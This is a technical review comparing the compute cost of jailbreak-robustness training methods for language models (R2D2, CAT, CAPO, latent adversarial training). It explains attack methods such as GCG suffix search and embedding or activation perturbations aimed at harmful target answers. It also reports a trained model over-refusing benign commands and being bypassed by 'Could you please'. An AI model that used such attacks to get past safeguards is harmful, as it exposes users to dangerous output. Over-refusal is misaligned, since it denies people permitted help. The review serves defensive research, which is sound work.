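# Comparing robustness training methods for language models at equal compute and equal data

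## Four ways of training a model to refuse, and what each spends

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a bomb. Users can often get around that training by rephrasing the request or appending a string of odd-looking text found by a search program. A prompt altered in this way is called a jailbreak. Robustness training aims to make models keep refusing when given jailbreaks. Most of it uses adversarial training, a method familiar from image classifiers, which repeatedly finds an alteration that makes the current model fail and trains the model on the altered input.

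The search for alterations can use far more compute than the training itself, and two groups reported that they had greatly reduced that compute. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained models against small shifts in the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. They claimed better robustness than R2D2, a compute-heavy method from earlier that year, with at least 299 times less compute. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied such shifts deeper in the network and matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the model.

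The runs behind these ratios differ in more than the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues compared their own models, which started as finished chat models, with a published R2D2 model that started as the base version of Mistral 7B, before any chat training. Going by the batch sizes and iteration counts, the R2D2 run processed 64,000 harmful examples and a run of CAT, the method that used less compute, processed 6,240 (own arithmetic). Sheshadri and colleagues started every run from the same Llama 2 chat model, but their R2D2 run used 6,558 times as much compute as plain refusal training, and their new method used nine times as much. So a run with less compute matched one with more, but it remains open how robust either method would be with the other's compute, and how much of the robustness comes from the prompts and the starting model.

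### Passes, success rates and the min-max problem

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings go through a stack of layers. Each layer produces new lists of numbers, called hidden activations, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Computing these probabilities from the input is called a forward pass. A backward pass starts from the loss, a score computed from the output, and works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change to each weight of the model or each number in its input.

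Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new examples, uses a forward and a backward pass on each example, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same gradient to adjust the input instead, holding the weights fixed. A training run's pass count includes both kinds of pass and counts each example separately, so a batch of 64 examples that a GPU processes at once counts as 64.

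Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer. The definition that most of this literature uses comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, the benchmark paper that also introduced R2D2:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\bigl(f_T(x_i),\, y\bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ test cases (prompts meant to bring out a harmful behaviour $y$), $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply cut off after $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Under the string-matching classifiers of earlier papers, changing $T$ alone shifted ASR by up to 30 percent, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512. ASR also depends on the attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) criticises measuring ASR at a fixed number of queries because this ignores differences in how much effort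 each attack takes.

Any training that rewards refusals can cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the published R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", but answered both when the user began with "Could you please". Harmful training prompts tend to be commands, and the model had apparently learnt to refuse commands.

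Adversarial training in its standard form is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The weights are $\theta$, the prompt is $x$, the answer the trainer wants is $y$, and $T(x)$ is the set of alterations $\delta$ available to the attacker. (This $T$ is not the reply length above.) The inner maximum is the inner attack, a search for the alteration that hurts the current model most. The outer minimum is the weight update that follows. Trainers solve both parts only approximately. For each batch, they freeze the weights, take a few attack steps, then unfreeze the weights and make one update on the altered input.

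Attacks on refusals have a target. Someone who wants bomb instructions gains nothing from a model that merely fails to refuse and talks nonsense, so the inner attack usually looks for the $\delta$ that makes one particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$ as likely as possible:

$$\delta(x,\hat{y}) = \arg\min_{\delta' \in T(x)} \bigl[-\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta')\bigr]$$

The compute this search takes depends mainly on what $T(x)$ contains. If the attacker may only swap or append tokens, the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the attacker can't move smoothly between them by following a gradient. If the attacker may add small real numbers to embeddings or activations, a few gradient steps are enough.

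### Refusal training

Refusal training (RT) has no inner attack. Its raw material is a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y$ and, in the version that serves as the baseline here, a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ to the same prompt. Ordinary chat examples $(x_b, y_b)$ go in alongside. The loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{toward}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log\bigl(1-f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)\bigr)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_b\mid x_b)}_{\text{benign}}$$

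The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. A model could lower both losses by refusing everything, which the benign loss discourages.

All the methods that follow use this structure, but some change the away loss. The version above flattens out near zero once the harmful answer is improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues could not find a model with it that was both robust and useful, so they minimise $\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x)$ instead. This loss has no lower bound, and in their early experiments it dominated training and produced models that stopped answering benign requests. They therefore clamp it at −5 (−7.5 for Llama 2) and the toward loss at 0.5.

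Sheshadri and colleagues prompted Mistral 7B with examples from AdvBench, an existing list of harmful requests, to write new ones. They filtered the new requests by length, grouped them by similarity and kept one per group. Zephyr 7B, a chat model that tends to comply, wrote the harmful answers, and Llama 2 chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals. For benign data they used UltraChat, a public collection of instructional conversations. In the Llama 2 runs, they alternated refusal training with ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat. In the Llama 3 runs, they used UltraChat to penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from the original model's, and found that this generally worked better.

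Each harmful prompt takes two forward and two backward passes, one of each for the refusal and one of each for the harmful answer. Each chat example takes one forward and one backward pass.

### R2D2

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) runs an inner attack before that update, and the attack can change the text of the prompt. The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), rewrites tokens of a test case to make the model more likely to produce a given target string. Because tokens are discrete, the gradient only suggests which replacements might help, and GCG has to test them. At each step it computes one gradient, draws 512 candidate rewrites, runs the model on each and keeps the best. Xhonneux and colleagues count 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to produce a single test case from scratch against a model with 7 billion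 parameters.

That is hopeless inside a training loop, and R2D2 gets round it by never starting from scratch if it can help it. It keeps a pool of $N$ test cases, each with its target string, from one batch to the next. An iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw $n$ test cases at random from the pool.
2. Improve each of them with $m$ steps of GCG against the model as it now stands, and put the improved versions back.
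3. Compute the away loss on the target strings and the toward loss on one fixed refusal string, both with the attacked test cases as prompts, and add a benign loss on ordinary chat data.
4. Update the weights. After every $L$ updates, reset $K$ percent of the pool, which keeps the test cases varied.

Mazeika and colleagues ran this for 500 iterations with a pool of 180 test cases. They used eight test cases per iteration, with five GCG steps on each, and reset 20 percent of the pool every 50 updates. UltraChat again served as benign data. The run took 16 hours on a machine with eight A100s. On average, each place in the pool was selected about 22 times and received about 111 GCG steps, spread over the successive test cases that resets put there (my calculation). The idea of carrying attacks over instead of recomputing them comes from work on images, where it also saved compute.

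Each R2D2 draw takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes before the weights change. Xhonneux and colleagues, who worked from the code repository, describe a run of 2,000 iterations with 32 attacked test cases in a batch of 256, which is far larger than the run in the paper. Any ratio that includes R2D2's compute depends on which description is right.

R2D2 updates the model's own weights, according to the algorithm Mazeika and colleagues describe. Because it starts from base Mistral, the model must also be trained to chat, which uses some of the UltraChat data.

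### CAT and CAPO

CAT keeps the toward, away and benign losses and replaces the token search with a shift of the embeddings. To each token embedding of a harmful prompt it adds a vector $\delta_i$, whose length may not exceed a bound $\epsilon$. The attack then climbs the gradient of the harmful answer's probability:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t})\bigr)$$

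With no candidates to score, each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and Xhonneux and colleagues use ten steps per harmful prompt. They set $\epsilon$ relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, at 0.05 for the Llama 2 and Mistral models and 0.075 for Zephyr. For CAT on the small Gemma and Phi-3 models, the paper's text gives 0.1 but its table of settings gives 0.3, so anyone repeating those runs has to choose between them.

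The shifted embeddings correspond to no text, so no user could type them. CAT therefore relies on the hypothesis that a model which refuses under every small shift of its embeddings will also refuse when someone changes the words, and the group set out to test this. The hypothesis is plausible in one respect, because a shift can move in directions that no token substitution allows. It is less plausible for jailbreaks that rewrite the whole request, because their embeddings may fall far outside the $\epsilon$-ball.

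The group uses the same shift for both the toward loss and the away loss. A separate attack for each would fit the min-max form more closely but take more compute, and the group left it for later. Seven in eight training examples are chat data from UltraChat. The harmful prompts come from the adversarial training set that accompanies HarmBench, and the refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that." To save memory, the group stores the weights at 4-bit precision and trains only LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank matrices added alongside the frozen weights. This saving doesn't show up in a count of passes, because a pass through a model with adapters still counts as one pass.

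CAPO drops the chat data. It adapts a technique for training on preferences, in which the model sees a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and a frozen copy of the starting model, $\theta_0$, serves as the reference:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}, \qquad L = \Bigl(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Bigr)^2$$

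The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the trained model, under attack, favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the starting model did without an attack. The loss is smallest when $h$ equals $1/(2\beta)$ and grows again if the model overshoots. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the value for Gemma, the target is 2, so the refusal's odds against the harmful answer should rise by a factor of about 7.4 (own arithmetic). Once the model reaches the target, the loss no longer pushes it to change, and the method relies on this to prevent blanket refusal without any benign examples. Only the trained model is attacked; training became unstable when the frozen copy of the starting model also received the attacked prompt. Because the frozen copy sees only the original prompt, a trainer can compute its two reference values once per example and store them.

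All 64 prompts in a CAPO batch are harmful, compared with eight in a CAT batch. Each harmful prompt needs an inner attack, so a CAPO batch takes more compute than a CAT batch of the same size, even though the attack is identical.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the embeddings to the hidden activations. The reasoning is that later layers represent text more abstractly, so that a small push there can bring about a failure for which an attacker would need an elaborate prompt. Earlier versions were untargeted: the attack pushed the model away from the right answer without caring where it went. Sheshadri and colleagues made it targeted. Write $a(x)$ for the activations at the attacked layer. For each harmful prompt the attack then minimises

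$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\bigl(\hat{y}\mid a(x)+\delta\bigr) - \log\bigl(1-P(y\mid a(x)+\delta)\bigr), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

This is the refusal training loss with the labels swapped. The attack moves the model towards the harmful answer and away from the refusal. The weight update then does the reverse under the same $\delta$, with an added benign loss on unperturbed chat data. The attack perturbs only the prompt positions.

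In the jailbreak experiments, the group attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each under its own bound, because they had found that attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one. They also kept the embedding attack, so their full method adds both embedding-space adversarial training and latent perturbations to refusal training. Comparing it with refusal training alone therefore changes two things at once, but they also ran a baseline without the latent perturbations.

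The paper reports compute only as a ratio, nine times the passes of refusal training, and gives the same ratio for the middle version. It does not state the number of inner steps. Each inner step scores two answers, the refusal and the harmful one, while each step of CAT's attack scores only the harmful one, so equal step counts would not mean equal passes. The paper also does not say whether the jailbreak runs updated all the weights or only adapters. Its experiments on removing knowledge from models used both.

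*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the inner attack's compute more directly. He, Lin and colleagues applied LAT to language models that work as classifiers and perturbed a single layer, and eight inner steps used about two-thirds of the total compute. To reduce compute, they ran the inner attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward blocks, and trained only a correction to the activations, 0.0118 percent of the parameters. Together these changes cut the compute per training step by 29.6 percent on average, while robustness fell moderately. These figures are for classification, and a chat model that has to write out its refusals may behave differently.

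Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, went further and removed the inner search. They subtract the model's average activation on a sample of harmless prompts from its average on a sample of harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusal. They then replace each harmful prompt's component along that direction with the value typical of harmless prompts, and train the model to refuse anyway. Computing the averages takes a few extra forward passes per batch. To support using this in place of a real attack, they showed that four different jailbreak methods all shifted activations against the refusal direction, and that restoring it sharply reduced the attacks' success. The training would not cover an attack that left this direction unchanged.

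The original runs of the main methods differ in their prompts, and where the papers are explicit, in the weights they update, as well as in the attack:

| Method and run | What the inner attack changes | Inner steps per harmful example | Harmful prompts | Benign data | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, Sheshadri and colleagues | Nothing | None | Synthetic requests from Mistral 7B, with AdvBench examples as seeds | UltraChat | Not stated |
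| R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues | Tokens of the test case | 5 GCG steps per draw, each with 513 forward passes and 1 backward | Persistent pool of 180 test cases | UltraChat | The model's own weights, going by the algorithm |
| CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues | Token embeddings | 10, each with 1 forward pass and 1 backward | HarmBench's adversarial training set | UltraChat, 7 examples to every harmful one | Low-rank adapters |
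| CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues | Token embeddings | 10, each with 1 forward pass and 1 backward | HarmBench's adversarial training set | None; frozen starting model as reference | Low-rank adapters |
| Targeted LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues | Token embeddings and activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Not stated; total passes 9 times refusal training | Same synthetic requests as refusal training | UltraChat | Not stated |

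## Counting the compute of attacks generated during training

An inner attack adds passes for every harmful example at every weight update. The number depends on a few settings, so a reader can calculate the total from a paper's appendix without running any code. Xhonneux and colleagues did this for R2D2, CAT and CAPO with a separate expression for each, but all three expressions are cases of one formula.

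### A formula for the pass count

Suppose a run makes $T$ weight updates. Each batch holds $b_u$ benign examples and $b_a$ harmful ones, and the inner attack takes $K$ steps on each harmful example, scoring $N$ candidate rewrites per step. The numbers of forward passes $F$ and backward passes $B$ are then

$$F = T\bigl(b_u + 2b_a + b_a K(N+1)\bigr), \qquad B = T\bigl(b_u + 2b_a + b_a K\bigr)$$

The terms $b_u$ and $2b_a$ count the passes for the update, which takes one forward and one backward pass per benign example and two of each per harmful example. The last term counts the passes for the attack. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass for the gradient, plus one forward pass per candidate. A continuous attack has no candidates, so $N=0$ and the forward and backward counts are equal. Refusal training has no attack steps, so $K=0$.

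R2D2, CAT and CAPO each use four passes per harmful example to update the model. Generating the attack adds 2,570 passes per example under R2D2 and 20 under CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried CAPO with a single inner step, which adds two passes.

The product $Tb_a$ is the number of harmful examples the run processes, counting repeats. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022), a paper on image models, similarly splits run time into passes per example, number of examples and number of rounds through the data, and treats each as a separate way to reduce run time. A run that makes many attack steps on few harmful prompts can therefore have the same pass count as one that makes few steps on many.

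Some methods need extra terms. LAT's attack scores two answers at each step, so $K$ becomes $2K$. The ninefold compute that Sheshadri and colleagues report would be consistent with eight such steps. The update would take four passes and the attack 32, for a total of 36, compared with four for refusal training (own arithmetic). This holds only if their count excludes the chat data; otherwise, the attack must have used more steps. For CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues do not count the frozen copy's two forward passes per example. Those passes would add about 8 percent if the trainer recomputed them every time (own arithmetic). A KL penalty on benign data also takes a forward pass through the original model for each benign example.

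### From passes to FLOPs

The formula treats all passes as equal, which they aren't. A finer unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as a multiplication or an addition. He and colleagues estimate FLOPs with rules from research on how models scale. For a model with $P$ parameters and an input of $D$ tokens, they charge:

- $2PD$ for a forward pass, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token;
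- $4PD$ for a backward pass that computes gradients for all the weights;
- $2PD$ for a backward pass that computes a gradient only for a perturbation.

In a backward pass, carrying the gradient back through the layers takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Computing the weight gradients takes about the same amount again, but an inner attack can skip this step because the weights are frozen. Training only low-rank adapters also skips most of this step, though the gradient must still pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapters.

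With these rules the pass formula becomes a FLOP formula, if all inputs have the same length:

$$C = T P D\,\bigl[\,2b_aK(N+2) + (2+g)(b_u+2b_a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $g$ is 4 when the trainer updates all the weights and about 2 with adapters. The first term is the compute for the attack, and the second is the compute for the update.

One R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many passes as one CAT attack, and also 128.5 times as many FLOPs (own arithmetic), because a candidate's forward pass and a perturbation's backward pass both count as $2PD$ FLOPs. Passes and FLOPs give different ratios when all the weights are trained. On a harmful example, CAT takes six times as many passes as refusal training, but only four times as many FLOPs if refusal training updates all the weights and CAT updates adapters (own arithmetic). Counting passes overstates the attack's share of the compute in a run that trains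 all the weights.

### The FLOP accounting of He and colleagues

He et al. trained classifiers, so their update has two losses, one on the clean input and one on the attacked input. The table gives their terms per training example in multiples of $PD$. Here $\rho_a$ is the fraction of layers above the attacked layer, $\rho_r$ is the fraction above the layer where their own method applies its trained correction, and $q$ is the size of the pruned copy that generates their attacks, relative to the full model.

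| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes in the attack | Backward passes in the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT, all weights trained | $2(K+3)$ | $2K\rho_a$ | $8$ | $14 + 2K(1+\rho_a)$ |
| CAT, adapters trained | $2(K+2)$ | $2K$ | $4$ | $8 + 4K$ |
| Pruned copy with a trained correction | $4 + 2Kq$ | $2Kq\rho_a$ | $4\rho_r$ | $4 + 4\rho_r + 2Kq(1+\rho_a)$ |

The table leaves out the tiny terms for the adapters and the correction. Of LAT's three extra forward passes, one computes the clean loss, one computes the adversarial loss, and one only records the shape of the activations. The last is an implementation detail, and it makes up nearly 5 percent of the FLOPs on Llama 3.1 8B (own arithmetic).

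For R2D2, He and colleagues add up every pass of the token search at $2PD$, add the fine-tuning at $6PD$ and divide by the number of 512-token blocks in the training data. The search accounts for over 97 percent of the total. The result is 3,750 trillion FLOPs per step on Llama 3.1 8B and 331 trillion on Qwen 2.5 3B, which is 22 times and 5 times the figure for LAT (own arithmetic). Part of the difference between the two models probably comes from the batch size, which was four on Llama and eight on the other models. The number of updates per round was the same, so each round on Llama spread its attacks over half as many training examples. Training longer on the same stored attacks would lower R2D2's FLOPs per step without reducing its total compute.

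For LAT with 7.5 billion parameters, 512 tokens, eight inner steps and an attack at layer 4 of 32, the rules give 167.0 trillion FLOPs, matching the paper's reported figure. CAT comes to 184.5 trillion, even though it trains only 0.56 percent of the weights, because it ran ten inner steps and LAT ran eight. With eight steps each, CAT would take 153.6 trillion, 8 percent less than LAT (own arithmetic).

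He and colleagues report an average cut of 29.6 percent in FLOPs per step relative to LAT, with cuts of 16 percent on Llama, 41 percent on Qwen and 31.5 percent on Pythia 1.4B. The Llama figure looks wrong because it matches the formula with $q=1$, which means no pruning. With the pruned copy, the cut should be about 28 percent (own arithmetic), so the average may understate the saving.

### Short, cached and partial passes

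Both formulas assume full-length inputs and full passes, and the assumption about length matters most. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from image models, which cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. A model of nearly constant size used 78.5 billion FLOPs per image with 785 tokens and 0.93 billion with 17 tokens, a factor of about 84 (own arithmetic), though each would count as one pass. In the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT cuts text off at 256 tokens and CAPO at 128, so a CAPO pass may take half as many FLOPs as a CAT pass.

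Token searches can also reuse computation. GCG usually puts its suffix after the request, so all the candidates at one step share the text before the suffix. A program can store the model's intermediate results for that shared text (prefix caching) and run only the tokens that follow. If the request has 100 tokens and the suffix and target answer total 50, caching cuts the compute for scoring candidates to a third (own arithmetic). A FLOP estimate that multiplies the number of passes by the full sequence length overstates the compute of a search that uses caching.

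Attacks on hidden activations allow a similar shortcut. He et al. stop the backward pass at the attacked layer but count a full forward pass at every step. The layers below the attack give the same output each time, so a trainer could store that output and start from there. Each inner step would then take $4\rho_a PD$ instead of $2(1+\rho_a)PD$, which is 8 percent less for an attack at layer 4 of 32 and 36 percent less for one at layer 18 of 36 (own arithmetic). The shortcut saves nothing for the full method of Sheshadri et al., which also perturbs the embeddings and so has to run the whole model.

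CAT stores weights at low precision (quantisation), but this doesn't change the FLOP estimate either, because He and colleagues use the full parameter count even for 4-bit runs. The passes may be slower, since the software usually has to convert the weights back to higher precision before multiplying.

### Time, GPU-hours and memory

GPU-hours are the time a run takes (its wall-clock time) multiplied by the number of GPUs. They come closest to what a run costs in money. They depend on caching, batching, input length, the model of GPU and the quality of the code.

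Sheshadri and colleagues report their comparison with R2D2 in both units, and the gap shrinks from over 700 times in passes to about 36 times in GPU-hours. The FLOP rules can't explain a difference this large because they treat the two attacks' passes alike. A likelier cause is that GCG's candidates at one step don't depend on each other, so a GPU can score many of them at once. Scoring them also doesn't require keeping activations for a backward pass, which leaves memory for large batches. The steps of a continuous attack on a prompt have to run one after another.

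Training times from another group also support this. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) combines continuous attacks with paraphrased jailbreaks. Replacing 10 percent of its training samples with ones attacked by 100 steps of GCG made training take five times as long (another passage in the paper puts the increase in compute at eight times). If GCG scored its usual 512 candidates on each of those samples and the rest of the run followed CAT's settings, the number of passes would have risen about 136 times (own arithmetic). The measured increase may be smaller because the group used a smaller search or reused attacks, or because writing the paraphrases already took up much of the original training time.

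By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, a CAPO update takes about five times as many passes as a CAT update (own arithmetic), but both updates took 3.2 seconds on one A100. CAPO's shorter inputs probably account for part of this discrepancy, but the paper doesn't explain the rest.

Dehghani and colleagues found similar reversals among model designs, with some models looking efficient by parameter count but inefficient by FLOPs, and others the reverse. A vision model with 48 layers looked better than a wider one on parameters and FLOPs, but not clearly better on speed, because a GPU can do more of the wide model's work in parallel. *The Framework Tax* (2023), on the efficiency of language model inference, also warns that FLOPs and parameter counts often fail to predict real speed.

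He and colleagues measured time and memory directly, on one type of GPU and with eight inner steps for every method:

| Model | Method | Seconds per step | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | CAT | 0.79 | 25.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | LAT | 0.65 | 25.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Their method | 0.44 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | CAT | 0.86 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | LAT | 0.65 | 56.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Their method | 0.57 | 14.8 |

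He and colleagues' method cut step time relative to LAT by 31.8 percent on Pythia and 12.7 percent on Qwen. The Pythia reduction nearly matches the estimated reduction in FLOPs. On Qwen the estimated reduction in FLOPs was 41 percent, and they attribute the shortfall to fixed overhead, such as launching operations on the GPU and moving data in memory.

The order of CAT and LAT in this table depends on whether compute is counted in FLOPs or seconds. At eight steps each, the FLOP rules put CAT 5 to 6 percent below LAT on Pythia and Qwen (own arithmetic, assuming the timed runs attacked the same layers as the main ones). In seconds, CAT was 21 percent slower on Pythia and 33 percent slower on Qwen, though it needed 9 percent less memory on Qwen. The timed part of the code differed between methods, so some of the difference in speed may come from the measurement.

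Peak memory, the most a run holds at any moment, determines whether the run fits on a given GPU. He and colleagues' method lowered it by 56.6 percent on Pythia and 73.8 percent on Qwen, far more than it lowered time. Training few weights cannot alone explain this reduction, since CAT also trains under 1 percent of the weights and needed nearly as much memory as LAT. Most of the memory probably goes to activations kept for the backward pass, which Dehghani and colleagues describe as a large part of what training needs.

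### An invented example

As an example, two methods train adapters on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and each processes one harmful example and no benign data. Method A searches over tokens for two steps, with 20 candidates per step, on inputs of 100 tokens. Method B attacks embeddings for ten steps on inputs of 400 tokens.

Method A takes 44 forward and 4 backward passes, and method B takes 12 of each. With adapters, every pass takes $2PD$ FLOPs, so method A uses 134 trillion FLOPs and method B uses 67 trillion. The time estimates assume that the GPU does 100 trillion FLOPs per second and that each call to the model adds a fixed 0.05 seconds.

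| Unit | Method A | Method B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 48 | 24 | B |
| FLOPs (trillions) | 67 | 134 | A |
| Seconds, one call per pass | 3.07 | 2.54 | B |
| Seconds, each step's candidates in one call | 1.17 | 2.54 | A |

Method A needs twice as many passes as method B but half the FLOPs, because its inputs are a quarter as long. The last two rows show the same attacks run without and with batching. When the passes run one at a time, method A loses its advantage to the fixed overhead of its 48 calls. When the program scores each step's 20 candidates together, method A makes only ten calls and takes less than half as long as method B.

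### Which units to report together

A comparison of robustness training methods should report forward and backward passes separately for the whole run, along with $T$, $b_u$, $b_a$, $K$, $N$ and the average number of tokens per pass, so that readers can redo the count under other rules. Per-step figures are not enough, because a method can use less compute per step but need more steps. Dehghani and colleagues make the same objection to counting training steps, since a change of optimiser can alter the number of steps almost arbitrarily.

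A paper should report total FLOPs alongside the number of forward and backward passes, explain how it counted the FLOPs, and show the attack's share separately. FLOPs are the best single unit for matching budgets because they account for input length and don't change with the GPU. The paper should also report GPU-hours and peak memory, along with the GPU model, the precision, the batch size and whether the program cached prefixes or scored candidates in batches. If FLOPs and GPU-hours rank two methods differently, the paper should report both rankings and limit any efficiency claim to the setup it measured.

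## Recomputing the claim that continuous attacks are hundreds of times cheaper

Xhonneux and colleagues claim that their methods need at least 299 times less compute than R2D2, and they show the calculation in an appendix. The arithmetic is correct except for one small error. The inputs are less reliable, because the calculation uses a much larger R2D2 run than the one in the HarmBench paper, and the reported training times don't match a run of that size.

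### The published count

The appendix applies the pass formula to each method. For R2D2 it assumes 2,000 updates on batches of 224 benign and 32 harmful examples, with five GCG steps on each harmful one:

$$F = 2000\,(224 + 2\cdot 32 + 32\cdot 5\cdot 513) = 164{,}736{,}000$$
$$B = 2000\,(224 + 2\cdot 32 + 32\cdot 5) = 896{,}000$$

Together these make 165,632,000 passes. CAT and CAPO take equal numbers of forward and backward passes, so one line each is enough:

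$$\text{CAT: } 2\cdot 780\,(54 + 2\cdot 8 + 8\cdot 10) = 234{,}000$$
$$\text{CAPO: } 2\cdot 360\,(2\cdot 64 + 64\cdot 10) = 552{,}960$$

The slip is in the CAT line, which uses 54 benign examples per batch. A batch of 64 with seven benign examples for every harmful one contains 56. Correcting this raises CAT's total by 1.3 percent, to 237,120 passes (own arithmetic). The breakdown below keeps the published 54. All its rows except the run settings, passes per attack and total are own arithmetic.

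| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Benign examples per update | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Attacked examples per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes per update, attack only | 82,240 | 160 | 1,280 |
| Passes per update, training losses | 576 | 140 | 256 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Attack's share of the total | 99.3% | 53% | 83% |
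| Harmful examples processed | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |

One R2D2 attack takes 128.5 times as many passes as one CAT or CAPO attack. Over the whole run, R2D2 takes 299.5 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT, or 698.5 times with the slip corrected (own arithmetic). Xhonneux and colleagues quote the smallest of the whole-run ratios, which is why they can write "at least". But when they introduce CAT, they also give 299 as the efficiency of continuous attacks themselves, which matches neither the ratio for the attack alone (128.5) nor the ratio for a CAT run (708).

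Over a whole run, R2D2 takes 299.5 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT, partly because it trains on more harmful examples. Counting benign data and weight updates, R2D2 takes 2,588 passes per harmful example, CAPO takes 24 and CAT takes 37.5. Per harmful example, R2D2 therefore takes 108 times as many passes as CAPO and 69 times as many as CAT. It also processes 2.8 times as many harmful examples as CAPO and 10.3 times as many as CAT. If R2D2 stopped after 195 updates, when it had attacked as many examples as CAT does, it would take 16.1 million passes, or 69 times CAT's total (all own arithmetic).

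Other runs in the same paper would give other ratios. The group trained Llama 2 with CAT for two epochs (rounds through the training data) instead of the five it used for the other models. If the number of updates shrank in proportion, that run took 93,600 passes, and R2D2 took about 1,770 times as many. CAPO with one inner step took 138,240 passes, and R2D2 took about 1,200 times as many (own arithmetic). The group chose these schedules for its own models, and R2D2 has no required training length.

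Converting passes to FLOPs would also narrow the gap between the two continuous methods. CAPO takes 2.4 times as many passes as CAT, but it truncates inputs at half the length. If inputs reach the length limit in both methods, CAPO takes 1.2 times as many FLOPs (own arithmetic). Computing a FLOP ratio for R2D2 requires the lengths of its attacked prompts and chat examples, which the appendix doesn't give.

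### Two accounts of the R2D2 run

Mazeika and colleagues describe a smaller run in the HarmBench paper, with 500 updates, eight test cases per iteration and five GCG steps on each test case. Xhonneux and colleagues cite the HarmBench code repository for a batch of 256 with 32 attacked examples, but give no source for the 2,000 updates. The cost table in *MixAT* combines the two accounts, so it doesn't show which is correct. It lists R2D2 with 2,000 steps and 16 hours on eight A100s and cites the HarmBench paper for both, but that paper reports 16 hours and 500 steps.

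Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,567.8 seconds for one R2D2 update on one A100 with Mistral. At that rate, 2,000 updates would take 871 A100-hours, 6.8 times the 128 A100-hours (16 hours on eight A100s) that Mazeika and colleagues report (own arithmetic). Either the published run was smaller than 2,000 updates of 32 test cases, or Mazeika and colleagues' code was far faster than the code Xhonneux and colleagues timed.

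"Eight test cases per iteration" is ambiguous on a machine with eight GPUs. It could mean eight in all, or eight on each GPU, which makes 64. A third reading combines the paper's 500 updates with the repository's 32 cases. The next table gives the total for each reading, assuming 224 benign examples per update. The number of benign examples hardly matters, since 224 of them add 448 passes to an update and eight attacks add 20,560. The last column divides the reported 128 A100-hours by the number of attacked cases, to show how fast the run must have been. All the totals and ratios except the first total are my own arithmetic.

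| Reading | Updates | Attacked cases per update | Total passes (millions) | Multiple of CAPO | Multiple of CAT | A100-seconds per attacked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by Xhonneux and colleagues | 2,000 | 32 | 165.6 | 299.5 | 708 | 7.2 |
| HarmBench paper, eight cases in all | 500 | 8 | 10.5 | 19 | 45 | 115.2 |
| HarmBench paper, eight cases per GPU | 500 | 64 | 82.6 | 149 | 353 | 14.4 |
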